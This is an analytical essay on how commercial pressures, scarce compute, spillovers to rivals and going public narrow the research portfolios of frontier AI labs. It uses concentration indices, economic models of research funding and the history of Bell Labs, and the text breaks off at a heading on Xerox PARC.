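# How commercial focus narrows the research portfolios of frontier AI labs

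## What is a lab's research portfolio, and how can one tell that it has narrowed?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some of these labs began with wide interests. DeepMind's researchers built AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI's early staff worked on robotics as well as language. Since then, the labs' main AI products have become chatbots and coding tools, both built on large language models, which learn to predict text. Exploratory research is work with uncertain results and no product in view when it starts. The worry about narrowing is that this kind of research lost people and computing power over the same period.

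OpenAI became commercial in steps. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 its leaders created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return, capped at 100 times their money for the first investors. The leaders said they made the change because they expected to spend billions of dollars on compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. In announcing it, OpenAI (2019) described a staff of about 100 "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". By July the company had a partnership with Microsoft, and Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted that deal with the founders' wish to keep powerful technology from giant corporations.

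ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview", to collect users' feedback and learn about the model's weaknesses. At the time, few people at the company expected it to become a business. It had a million users within five days. Some employees had bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the software developer Willison (2023) quotes.

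On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team, until then part of Google Research, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that the new unit had to move faster and "simplify the way we make decisions". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted "one focused team" whose research would help power the next products. But Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*, listed the subjects that would stay in Google Research, including theory, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. Anyone judging whether Google's research narrowed in 2023 first has to decide whether "the lab" means the merged unit or the whole company.

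In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's commercial arm took that form in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

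### Four things people call narrowing

A lab's research portfolio is the set of research lines it pursues, weighted by the staff and compute each receives. A list without these weights can mislead, because a lab may name a dozen subjects on its website while eleven of them share a handful of people. A line's share of staff can also differ from its share of compute. A large group of theorists uses little compute, while a small team that trains large models may use a great deal. A portfolio narrows when the lab pursues fewer lines or concentrates its resources on fewer of them.

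Writers use the word for at least four different events, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The plainest form of narrowing is closure, when a lab stops work on a subject. Closures usually become public when a lab disbands a team. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, cites two teams that OpenAI disbanded in 2024: the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, in May, and the AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for such systems, in October. But the research can continue without the team if its members join other groups and carry on with the same experiments. To establish a closure, one has to follow the people and the work after the team ends.

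A line of research can also continue while its share of the budget falls. The lab doesn't announce the change, and the researchers may notice only that they wait longer for chips. Whether they have fewer resources in absolute terms depends on how fast the lab's total budget is growing.

Redirection is harder to see from outside. Suppose a team that trained programs to play games now applies the same learning methods to a coding assistant. The team's headcount, compute and even name may stay the same, but its researchers are now trying to answer a different question, one closely related to the company's main product.

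Finally, a lab may continue a line of research but stop publishing it. This is not narrowing by the definition above, since the resources have not moved, but to a reader of journals and conference proceedings it looks the same as ending the research. It harms outsiders, who can no longer build on the results, but that harm is a loss of openness and calls for different remedies than narrowing does.

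### Measuring concentration

Researchers who study the breadth of science usually break diversity into variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly effort is spread over them), and disparity (how different the topics are from one another). A lab with five teams all tuning chatbots has some variety and perhaps perfect balance, but very little disparity.

For balance there is a simple measure, the concentration index. Write each line's share of the budget as a fraction, square the fractions and add them up:

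H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is the probability that two dollars picked at random from the research budget (or two chip-hours, or two researchers) belong to the same line of research. It reaches 1 when a single line takes everything. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of lines, meaning the number of equal-sized lines that would give the same concentration.

A lab might start with a budget of 100 units divided equally among five lines of research. Some years later, its budget might be ten times larger, with one line receiving 80% of it.

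| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 1,000 |
| Largest line | 20 (20%) | 800 (80%) |
| Each of the other four | 20 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Concentration index H | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65 |
| Effective number of lines | 5 | about 1.5 |

This lab has narrowed drastically by the index, from five effective lines to one and a half, yet each of the four small lines receives 2.5 times as much as before. A critic of the lab and its head of research could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same accurate figures.

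Growth on this scale is plausible. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose roughly ninetyfold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases kept by the research group Epoch AI. That total includes serving customers as well as research. For research and development alone, Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a lab's budget grew at that pace, a line of research could lose up to 44% of its share of the budget in a year and still receive as much money as before.

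Whether share or amount is the better guide depends on the work. A group that studies small models or proves theorems is better off with 2.5 times the money, but a group that has to run its experiments on the lab's newest model may not be, because each experiment costs more as the model grows. If that cost has also risen tenfold, the group in the table can afford only a quarter as many experiments as before.

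The index changes little when a lab drops a small line of research. If the lab in the table shuts one of its 5% lines and gives the money to the largest, H rises from 0.65 to 0.73 and the effective number falls from 1.5 to 1.4, even though the lab has abandoned an entire subject. Exploratory research is often small, so the index is least sensitive to the cuts that are of most concern here.

The other weakness is that the result depends on how the research is divided into lines, so anyone who wants a lab to look broad can subdivide its main business. Splitting the 80% line into four lines of 20% each (say training, reasoning, images and coding) lowers H to 0.17 and raises the effective number of lines from 1.5 to 5.9, even though spending hasn't changed.

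Accounting for disparity, or how different the lines are, partly solves this problem. To calculate Rao–Stirling diversity, one gives each pair of lines a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (unrelated), multiplies that distance by the two lines' shares, and adds up the results over all ordered pairs. When every distance is 1, the measure equals 1 − H, so the lab scores 0.35 before the split and 0.83 after it. If the four new sub-lines are only 0.1 apart, however, the split raises the score to just 0.40. The measure can also detect redirection, because a team's distance from the main product shrinks when its work moves closer to that product, even if its budget stays the same. However, somebody has to judge how far apart lines such as robotics and language are.

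*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) gives three reasons to value diversity of this kind. First, if the dominant method proves to have a serious flaw, a field with alternatives can switch to one of them. Second, some users need other methods, because deep learning, the dominant technique, learns from very large datasets, and education has less data than advertising. Third, new ideas often combine old ones, as AlphaGo combined deep learning with traditional tree search.

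All three reasons apply to a field, but only loosely to a single company. If five labs of equal size each pursue a single, different subject, each lab has an index of 1, but the five together have an index of 0.20. If each lab instead copies the later column of the table, each looks broader, with an index of 0.65, but the field is narrower because its index is also 0.65. A specialised lab does the field little harm if others cover what it drops, but the harm is greater when all labs specialise in the same thing.

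### What outsiders can observe

No frontier lab publishes how it divides staff and compute among its research lines, so outsiders can't calculate these indices properly. They work instead from four partial records.

Staff numbers are the most intuitive measure. Team pages, acknowledgements and professional profiles allow a rough count of who works on what, and departures are often public. Official categories tend to be too coarse to help. In 2019 OpenAI sorted its 100 people into capabilities, safety and policy, so a robotics engineer could move to language models without changing any of the figures. Headcounts also leave out compute, and a team without any may be unable to do much research.

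Spending on compute is a more direct measure of a lab's research portfolio, but it is much harder to learn. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024, which Epoch AI reconstructed from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch's analysts assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. They combined training and research into one $5 billion total because they could not tell how OpenAI separates the two. They also estimated the cost of the final training runs of released models, which Epoch AI later summarised as about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of the total. The remaining $4.5 billion or so paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research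 and other work in unknown proportions, so exploratory research could be a large part of it or a very small one.

Less information is available about other labs. Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's spending for 2025, again from press reports, but could not separate staff costs from the rest. Google and Meta run many other services on their own chips, and Epoch AI gives wide ranges for the computing power their AI work uses.

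Job postings have the advantage of being public and frequent. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles open in early March 2026 by type of work. Over a year, sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

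Those percentages can mislead, because a small share of a fast-growing firm can still be a lot of researchers. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3% of its list, so the whole list had about 700 openings, and about 50 of those were in research. That is half the number of people the company employed in 2019. Postings also describe the people a company lacks, and a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out. The split between sales and research doesn't show the balance among research lines. Postings are more useful for spotting new or revived work, such as the seven robotics roles at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind on the same lists.

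Papers give the longest record and the only one that shows what the research was about. Klinger and colleagues used a statistical model to sort a large collection of preprints by topic and found company research less diverse than academic research. But their study appeared in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Unpublished work also distorts this record more than any other. If a lab withholds mainly the results related to its products, its publications will look broader than its portfolio, and if it tells everyone to publish less, its publications will suggest a decline in research that didn't happen.

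The labs have good reasons to keep the full figures private. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use it in their own strategies. A table of spending by research line would be even more useful to a rival. Most of the cost of a new model goes into finding out what works, so Epoch AI reasons that a competitor who learned this could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A list of the research lines a lab had expanded or cut back would tell that competitor much of what works.

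## Why would a company pay for exploratory research, and why would it stop?

If a rival can copy a research result cheaply, a lab has a reason to keep the result secret, and perhaps not to do the research at all. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow both concluded that private firms spend too little on research, and that the shortfall is largest for basic research. Nelson made the argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Arrow made a more general one in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

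### Why firms spend too little

Arrow's argument starts with risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and firms avoid risks that they can't pass on. Insurance wouldn't help much, because an inventor who collects money for failing has less reason to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though Arrow thought this solution was imperfect.

The firm also keeps only part of the value it creates. Arrow's example was a metal that turns out to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits from the discovery, and so does an inventor who then tests related metals, but no workable patent would let the firm charge them all. Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

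Finally, information costs very little to pass on. Society gains most when everyone can use it for free, but then the firm that produced it earns nothing from it. The results of basic research are used mainly in other research, so their benefits are especially hard to predict and to charge for.

Nelson also argued in his 1959 paper that a firm with many lines of business is more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. By that reasoning, Google, which sells advertising, phones and cloud services, has more to gain from exploratory research than a company whose only product is a chatbot.

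Arrow also gave a reason to expect some narrowing even when nothing has gone wrong. At the start of an inquiry nobody knows which approach is best, so it makes sense to try many and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in. A lab that stopped training AI to play games once language models looked more promising might have been doing this. It is more worrying if a lab, expecting others to get most of the benefit, drops a line of research that still looks promising.

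### A worked example

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of producing something worth $1 billion in eight years. The firm would keep a fifth of that value, with the rest going to customers, rivals and the public. The firm discounts future income at 15% a year, so it treats $115 next year as equal to $100 today. Over eight years, this divides the payoff by 1.15⁸, or about 3.06.

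Value to society = 0.10 × 1,000 ÷ 3.06 ≈ 33

Value to the firm = 0.10 × 200 ÷ 3.06 ≈ 6.5

The firm would spend 10 to get 6.5, so it declines, and society loses a project worth more than three times its cost. The decision depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Value to the firm | Does it invest? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | No |
| The payoff comes in four years | 11.4 | Yes |
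| The firm discounts at 8% | 10.8 | Yes |
| The firm keeps 40% of the value | 13.1 | Yes |
| Rivals use the result and take sales worth 60 from the firm | 4.6 | No |

A patient owner, a strong patent or a monopoly can make a research project worth funding even if the science hasn't changed. A monopoly helps because a firm without competitors keeps more of the value its research creates. Changes in these conditions are one reason a company might fund exploratory research in one decade and stop in the next.

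In practice, nobody knows that the chance of success is 10%. Nelson (2006) wrote in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* that neither he nor Arrow had fully understood this difficulty. In many of the cases that economists later studied, those involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded", so they could hardly have given it a probability. Managers therefore have to rely on judgement, and a change of leadership or mood can end a line of research even when its prospects haven't changed.

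### When compute is scarce

The firm in the example turns down a project that would lose it money. A shortage of compute can also lead a lab to turn down profitable projects.

Suppose the lab keeps half of the value instead of a fifth. The project is now worth about 16 to the lab and still costs 10, all of it for the use of AI chips. If the lab can rent as many chips as it wants at that price, it should go ahead. But suppose it can't get more chips this year, and using the same chips to serve customers of its coding tool would bring in 20 one year from now. That income is worth 20 ÷ 1.15, or about 17, today. The lab therefore uses the chips for the coding tool and shelves a project that would have returned more than one and a half times its cost.

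The relevant price of compute is its opportunity cost, which is the 17 that the chips would have earned in their best other use, not the 10 that the lab pays for them. These numbers are plausible. According to prospectus figures reported by Forlini, Anthropic took in about $2 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That average covers the whole company and leaves out other costs, so it doesn't show what one more chip would have earned, but it does suggest that Anthropic had a profitable alternative to using compute for research.

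Turning the project down isn't necessarily bad for society. Customers also benefit from the coding tool, and if that benefit exceeds 33, the chips do more good there. But the lab compares only the value it can keep, and it usually keeps more of the value of a subscription than of a discovery.

Scarce compute should also affect different subjects from those Arrow worried about. It most restricts experiments that need many chips and hardly affects theoretical work. The pressure should ease when new data centres open, unless customer demand grows just as fast.

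### Why some firms pay anyway

Companies have nonetheless paid for a great deal of basic research. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why in a 1990 article, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* Part of his answer, according to AcaWiki's summary, was that established firms can wait for results. Some basic discoveries were also accidents, made by people trying to solve a practical problem. A firm may also need to do research to stay in touch with other researchers, or to show a buyer such as a government that it is competent.

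Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed the point about staying in touch in papers published in 1989 and 1990. They called a firm's ability to understand and use what others have published "absorptive capacity", and argued that it depends on expertise the firm gets partly by doing research itself. This partly reverses Arrow's conclusion about spillovers, because the more useful knowledge there is outside the firm, the more it gains from having researchers who can understand it.

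A company may not need to do much research of its own to build absorptive capacity. Lim (2000), in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, documented several ways of building it, including ties with outside scientists as well as basic research within the firm. A lab that wants only to keep up with robotics may need just a handful of specialists to read the papers and repeat some of the experiments. Absorptive capacity is therefore a good reason to keep many small lines of research, but a weak reason to make any of them large.

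Firms also do research when nobody else can do it for them. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, found that firms in the 1920s and 1930s invested in science where inventions depended on it and American universities lagged behind. These firms tended to be large and in industries with few competitors, so they could keep more of the benefit. Frontier labs are in a similar position when an experiment requires training a very large model, since few universities can pay for one. They have less reason to do work that a university can do just as well.

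By the end of the century, many companies had stopped filling that gap themselves. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) report in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* that research fell from 28% of American companies' spending on research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. They attribute the change largely to the growth of universities and the start-ups that grew out of them, which allowed large companies to buy inventions instead of making them. In their model, large companies can rely too much on start-ups. A large company profits from selling a start-up's invention even when other start-ups have similar ones, although society needs only one of them. The company may therefore neglect problems that only its own laboratory would have tackled. When start-ups are scarce, however, the model shows that a large company may do too much research itself to avoid sharing the profits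 with a partner.

### When rivals use the results

Arrow treated spillovers as value that a firm fails to collect. A direct competitor that uses the firm's research can do more damage, because it can also take sales that the firm already had. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, built a model of this with two competing firms. One of them does research, which makes its own inventions cheaper to develop and may do the same for its rival's. That firm should add research until, for the last dollar's worth,

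saving on its own inventions = profit lost to the rival's inventions + cost of the research.

Arora and colleagues then examined 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They measured the use of a firm's science by counting how often its own patents and those of close competitors cited its scientific papers. After they adjusted for events that affect a firm and its rivals alike, a 10% rise in citations by rivals was associated with the firm publishing about 1.4% fewer papers, and a 10% rise in citations by the firm itself with about 0.8% more. They don't claim that these relationships are causal.

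Over the same years, the balance shifted towards rivals. In 1990, patents cited a company's own research about as often as its rivals' research, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite rivals' research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues calculate that this shift could account for up to 40% of the decline in corporate publishing, which fell by about 60% relative to sales.

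That share is probably too high. The calculation appears to multiply each estimate by the full percentage rise in citations (350% for rivals, 150% for the firm's own use), an approximation that works only for small changes. Compounding the same estimates gives a fall in publishing of about 13%, or roughly a fifth of the actual decline. Spillovers to rivals still look like a real cause of the retreat from research, but a smaller one.

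The decline was smallest in the life sciences, where patents give the strongest protection, and larger in fields such as information technology. An AI lab more closely resembles the information technology firms if its competitors can adopt a method after reading about it. Such a lab can stop publishing its research, which is less drastic than ending it.

### Races and rewards

Competition can change which questions a firm works on, as well as how much research it does. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) describes two distortions. Firms race towards inventions that are easy but less valuable, and they favour difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value.

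Suppose two labs can each choose between a quick result, worth 30 to whichever finishes first, and a slow result worth 60 to society, of which the lab would keep a fifth, or 12. If both pursue the quick result, each has an even chance of winning and expects 15, so neither will switch to the slow one for 12. But the second lab adds nothing, since the first would have found the quick result anyway (assuming that a second team doesn't speed things up). It only reduces the first lab's expected gain from 30 to 15. Society gets 30, when it would have had 90 if the labs had pursued different results.

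Competition doesn't always favour small, safe steps, because firms are also drawn to difficult work that they can keep to themselves. A lab with more chips than its competitors may prefer research that needs a very large computer, because fewer rivals could copy it. The usual remedies, patents and prizes, don't reliably correct the direction of research. They may leave society worse off than no policy at all, according to an earlier abstract of the paper reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017).

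Less competition might not help either. Arrow compared a monopolist, protected from new entrants, with an inventor in a competitive industry. If an existing product earns 100 and a radically better one would earn 130, the monopolist gains only 30 by inventing it, while a newcomer gains the full 130. A company that dominated the market for language models would have the same weak incentive to look for a replacement. This doesn't describe frontier labs well today, because they face many strong rivals.

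A lab's research can also narrow without any decision by its leaders. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured task, the employee will neglect the other, and the employer may do better to pay a flat salary. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. In an AI lab, a benchmark score or a rise in sales appears within weeks, whereas the value of an exploratory project may take years to become clear. Researchers who want promotion or more chips have good reason to switch to projects with visible results, even if the lab's leaders want both kinds of work. A possible remedy, based on Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, is to give the two tasks to different people and judge them differently.

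### What going public does

Selling shares to the public gives a firm more money for research, but also more owners who may want quick returns. Simply comparing a firm's work before and after it goes public can't show which matters more. Firms often go public just after a breakthrough, so their next inventions would probably have been less impressive anyway.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) avoided this problem by comparing firms that went public with firms that filed to go public and then withdrew. According to Andrews (2013), the study covered about 40,000 patents and nearly 2,000 American technology companies that filed between 1985 and 2003. The two groups were similar in size, age and research spending when they filed.

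Weaker firms might still have been more likely to withdraw their filings. Bernstein therefore relied on chance movements in the NASDAQ, a stock index dominated by technology firms, during the two months after each filing. When the index fell, many firms called off their plans to list for reasons unrelated to their research. As a check, Bernstein looked at two-month movements at other times, when they couldn't affect the decision to list, and found no effect on later innovation.

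In the five years after a firm went public, the novelty of its inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. The number of patents didn't change, so firms seem to have chosen more conventional projects rather than invented less. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a firm that had gone public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The firms hired new inventors and bought other companies. After five years, purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios and were better than their own. *Going Public* (2015), a separate study, predicts that firms will innovate more after listing but take fewer risks.

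Caution among managers is one likely cause, since the fall was much larger at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so had less protection from investors. But the new money may also have let firms start selling what they had already invented, and private firms may have been doing too much speculative research. Bernstein (2012) warned in *IPOs and Innovation* against concluding that listing harms innovation overall. Inventors who leave often start new companies, and the prospect of going public may encourage people to found technology firms.

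Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. If it follows the pattern, by late 2031 it will be doing at least as much research as a similar private company, but more of that research will refine existing methods. Some of its leading researchers will have left, and it will be buying more of its new ideas from outside.

Going public might not push Anthropic's research towards conventional projects, for several reasons. Anthropic was already earning billions of dollars a quarter before it listed, so some of the shift may have happened earlier. Its main product also depends unusually heavily on continuing research, because customers can switch to a competitor's better model. That gives investors a reason to support ambitious work on language models, though not on subjects far from them. If compute is the main constraint, the money from the offering could even help exploratory research. And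 Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation may give its managers some protection from investors, although Bernstein's study doesn't test that arrangement.

The outcome will also be hard to judge. Patents are a poor record of research at a lab that protects its methods mainly by secrecy, and researchers can't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that withdrew its public offering.

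### What the evidence should show

These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about which lines of research shrink, when, and what happens to them afterwards.

| Possible cause | What one would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute | Projects that need many chips and are far from the product shrink first, and some return when capacity grows | Cheap projects close just as often, or cuts last long after the shortage ends |
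| Spillovers to rivals | Labs publish less before they research less, and keep the work that feeds their own products | Labs drop work that they could have used and kept secret |
| Races | Competing labs crowd into the same quick projects | Competing labs specialise in different slow projects |
| Rewards for measurable work | Researchers drift away from exploratory projects that still have a budget, and separate units hold on to them better | Projects end only when leaders cancel them |
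| A narrow product range | Google keeps more lines of research than labs with fewer products | Google narrows as much as the others |
| Better supply from outside | The work continues at universities and start-ups, and the labs buy or adopt the results | The work stops everywhere |
| Disappointing results | Labs drop a subject after its results fall behind, and outside researchers lose interest too | The subject soon thrives elsewhere |
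| Going public | Anthropic's research becomes more conventional after 2026, compared with that of private labs | Private labs change in the same way at the same time |

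## What happened to Bell Labs and Xerox PARC?

Bell Labs and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) belonged to American companies that had monopolies when the laboratories did their best-known work. Both studied subjects far from the products that funded their research. Their histories span decades, so they offer a test of some of these explanations over a longer period than the AI labs have existed.

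### How telephone bills paid for physics

The telephone company AT&T ran a group of businesses called the Bell System. In 1956 the Bell System controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls in the United States and 85% of those for local calls. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on research from Bell Labs.

From 1934, regulators limited Bell's rate of return. Bell could charge customers enough to cover its costs, including research, and earn a set profit on the money it had invested. If it cut research, regulators could eventually lower its prices, so shareholders had little to gain. John Rowell, a former member of the research staff, called the arrangement "a tax on telephone bills" in Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991).

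The tax on customers that paid for Bell's research was small. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Bell System spent 2–3% of its revenue on research and development between 1966 and 1982. In the 1980s, the research area received a tenth of Bell Labs' budget. If it received the same share of the Bell System's R&D spending in the earlier period, research cost customers about a quarter of a cent of every dollar they paid. Most of the remaining R&D money went to development.

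When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would help with electric communication, so the managers supported many. By 1950 the laboratory employed 6,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954, and founded information theory in 1948. Because of this broad support for research, together with wartime work on radar and other military projects, by 1956 58% of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications.

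Bell left many of these inventions unused. A government investigation in 1934 found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of them. That year, Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs. AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded. The monopoly could afford to explore widely, but like the monopolist Arrow described, it had little incentive to replace its own products.

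### The decree of 1956

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, arguing that the two shut other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the separation. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-backed settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone who asked, and later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

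Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to measure what happens when a dominant company's patents become free to use. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if the licence is free, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, field and number of citations up to 1949. Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups about equally often. In 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, they began to cite Bell's patents more. The gap closed in 1960, around the time the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

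Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent an extra 0.020 times a year, a 17% rise over the 0.115 citations that Watzinger and colleagues would otherwise have expected. Individual inventors and young, small companies raised their citations by 32%, and everyone else by 6%. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents, including General Electric and RCA, showed no increase, so it is unlikely that growing interest in Bell's fields explains the rise. The researchers valued the additional inventions at $5.7 billion at most, a figure that assumes nobody would have made any of them without the free licences.

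The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals had few customers even with free access to the patents. The effects were large in other industries. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, credited the lawsuit and Bell's liberal licensing with getting the independent semiconductor industry started.

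Bell Labs doubled its staff between 1950 and 1960, to 12,000, even though Bell had to give away inventions. This is a weak test of the theory that companies do less research when others benefit from it, because Bell could still charge for new patents and recover its costs from telephone customers, and most of the companies that benefited were selling things that Bell couldn't sell.

The decree had a clearer effect on the direction of research. It left Bell with only its telecommunications business, so Bell shifted its research towards that field, and the share of its patents in the field rose. Bell Labs' research narrowed while the lab was still growing. This response follows from Nelson's argument that a firm with many lines of business has more uses for unexpected results.

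### After the break-up

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time it won a break-up. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional groups. It kept Western Electric, its long-distance service and most of Bell Labs, but it lost its captive customers. Western Electric's share of the equipment the local companies bought fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

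For several years the research survived better than many people had feared. Bell Labs' total budget rose faster than inflation, from $1.6 billion in 1981 to about $2.9 billion in 1991, and the research area still employed about 1,200 scientists. But in July 1990 the head of research, Arno Penzias, told the staff that the era of university-style research was over. Managers planned to reverse the research area's mix of 60% physical sciences and 40% software within about five years, and to cut the physics staff and budget by 15–20%.

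That plan would leave the concentration index unchanged, since 0.6² + 0.4² is 0.52 whichever subject has the larger share. The plan moved research closer to the company's business without concentrating it further. But Kumar Patel, who ran the materials division, expected the laboratory to study fewer topics, and said that the days "when any good science was acceptable" were gone. The change was gradual. In 1991 the astrophysicist Tony Tyson was still photographing distant galaxies at Bell Labs, and Physics Today reported that one manager defended the project as a demanding test of light sensors and large databases.

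The break-up seems to have broadened research outside Bell. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had been active with 6,144 closely related groups in which it had not. After AT&T agreed to the break-up in 1982, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). The number of narrow subcategories with at least one new patent also rose by 7%, or by 8.9% excluding Bell's own patents.

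Bell's successor companies themselves filed about 107 fewer patents a year, or 24% fewer, than Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate Bell would have filed without the break-up. The estimate is based on a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. But using a similar method, Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the successors filed about 16 more high-impact patents a year, meaning patents among the most cited tenth in their field.

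This is good evidence that breaking up a dominant company can broaden a field even if the company's own laboratory suffers. It is weaker evidence about exploratory science, because patents record useful inventions, which an astrophysicist or a theorist may never produce. Watzinger and Schnitzer also point to four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the leading prize in computing, for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. One of those Turing Awards went to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. But the scientists had joined a laboratory that the monopoly built, and the study's main period ends in 1990, before most of the decline in basic research.

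AT&T spun off its equipment business, including most of Bell Labs, as Lucent Technologies in 1996. When the telecommunications industry slumped in 2001, Lucent set out to cut its workforce to half its peak. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) put the number of researchers at about 600, half as many as in 1999. Lucent still planned to spend 12–13% of its revenue on research and development, but its revenue had collapsed.

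Lucent was also separating its chip business into a new company, Agere, which took 275 scientists from Bell Labs. Their transfer may account for almost half of the fall in the number of researchers, so some of the work moved to Agere instead of ending, but Agere soon laid off many of them. Lucent then sold its optical fibre business, and another 50 people went with it. Philip Platzman, a theorist who had worked at Bell Labs for 41 years, said that a physicist with an idea about fibre now had to make arrangements with another company.

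Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in late 2006. *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008), a Laser Focus World summary of a *Nature* article, reported that only four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department by August 2008. The company's vice president of research told Feder (2008), in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs*, that about 20% of the 850 staff, or 170 people, were doing "undirected research". These accounts can both be true, because researchers at Bell Labs could still follow their own ideas, but mainly in subjects close to the company's business, such as networking, optics and computer science.

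| | All researchers | Basic physical sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | no comparable figure | 300–400 |
| 1984 and 1991 | about 1,200 | no comparable figure |
| Late 1990s | about 1,200 | about 110 |
| 2001 | about 600 | about 60 |
| 2008 | 850 (all staff) | 4 (fundamental physics only) |

The definitions behind these counts vary, but the counts show that losing the monopoly changed what Bell Labs studied and that the laboratory shrank later, because revenue fell. Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* reports a common account of the decline from Tyson, who spent 37 years at Bell Labs. He said that the monopoly had made its science possible and that the laboratory had gone downhill continuously since 1984. That fits the number of physicists, which fell by about two-thirds while the total stayed roughly level, but the total halved only after 1999, when Lucent's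 sales collapsed. Nokia acquired Bell Labs when it bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016.

### What Xerox did with PARC's inventions

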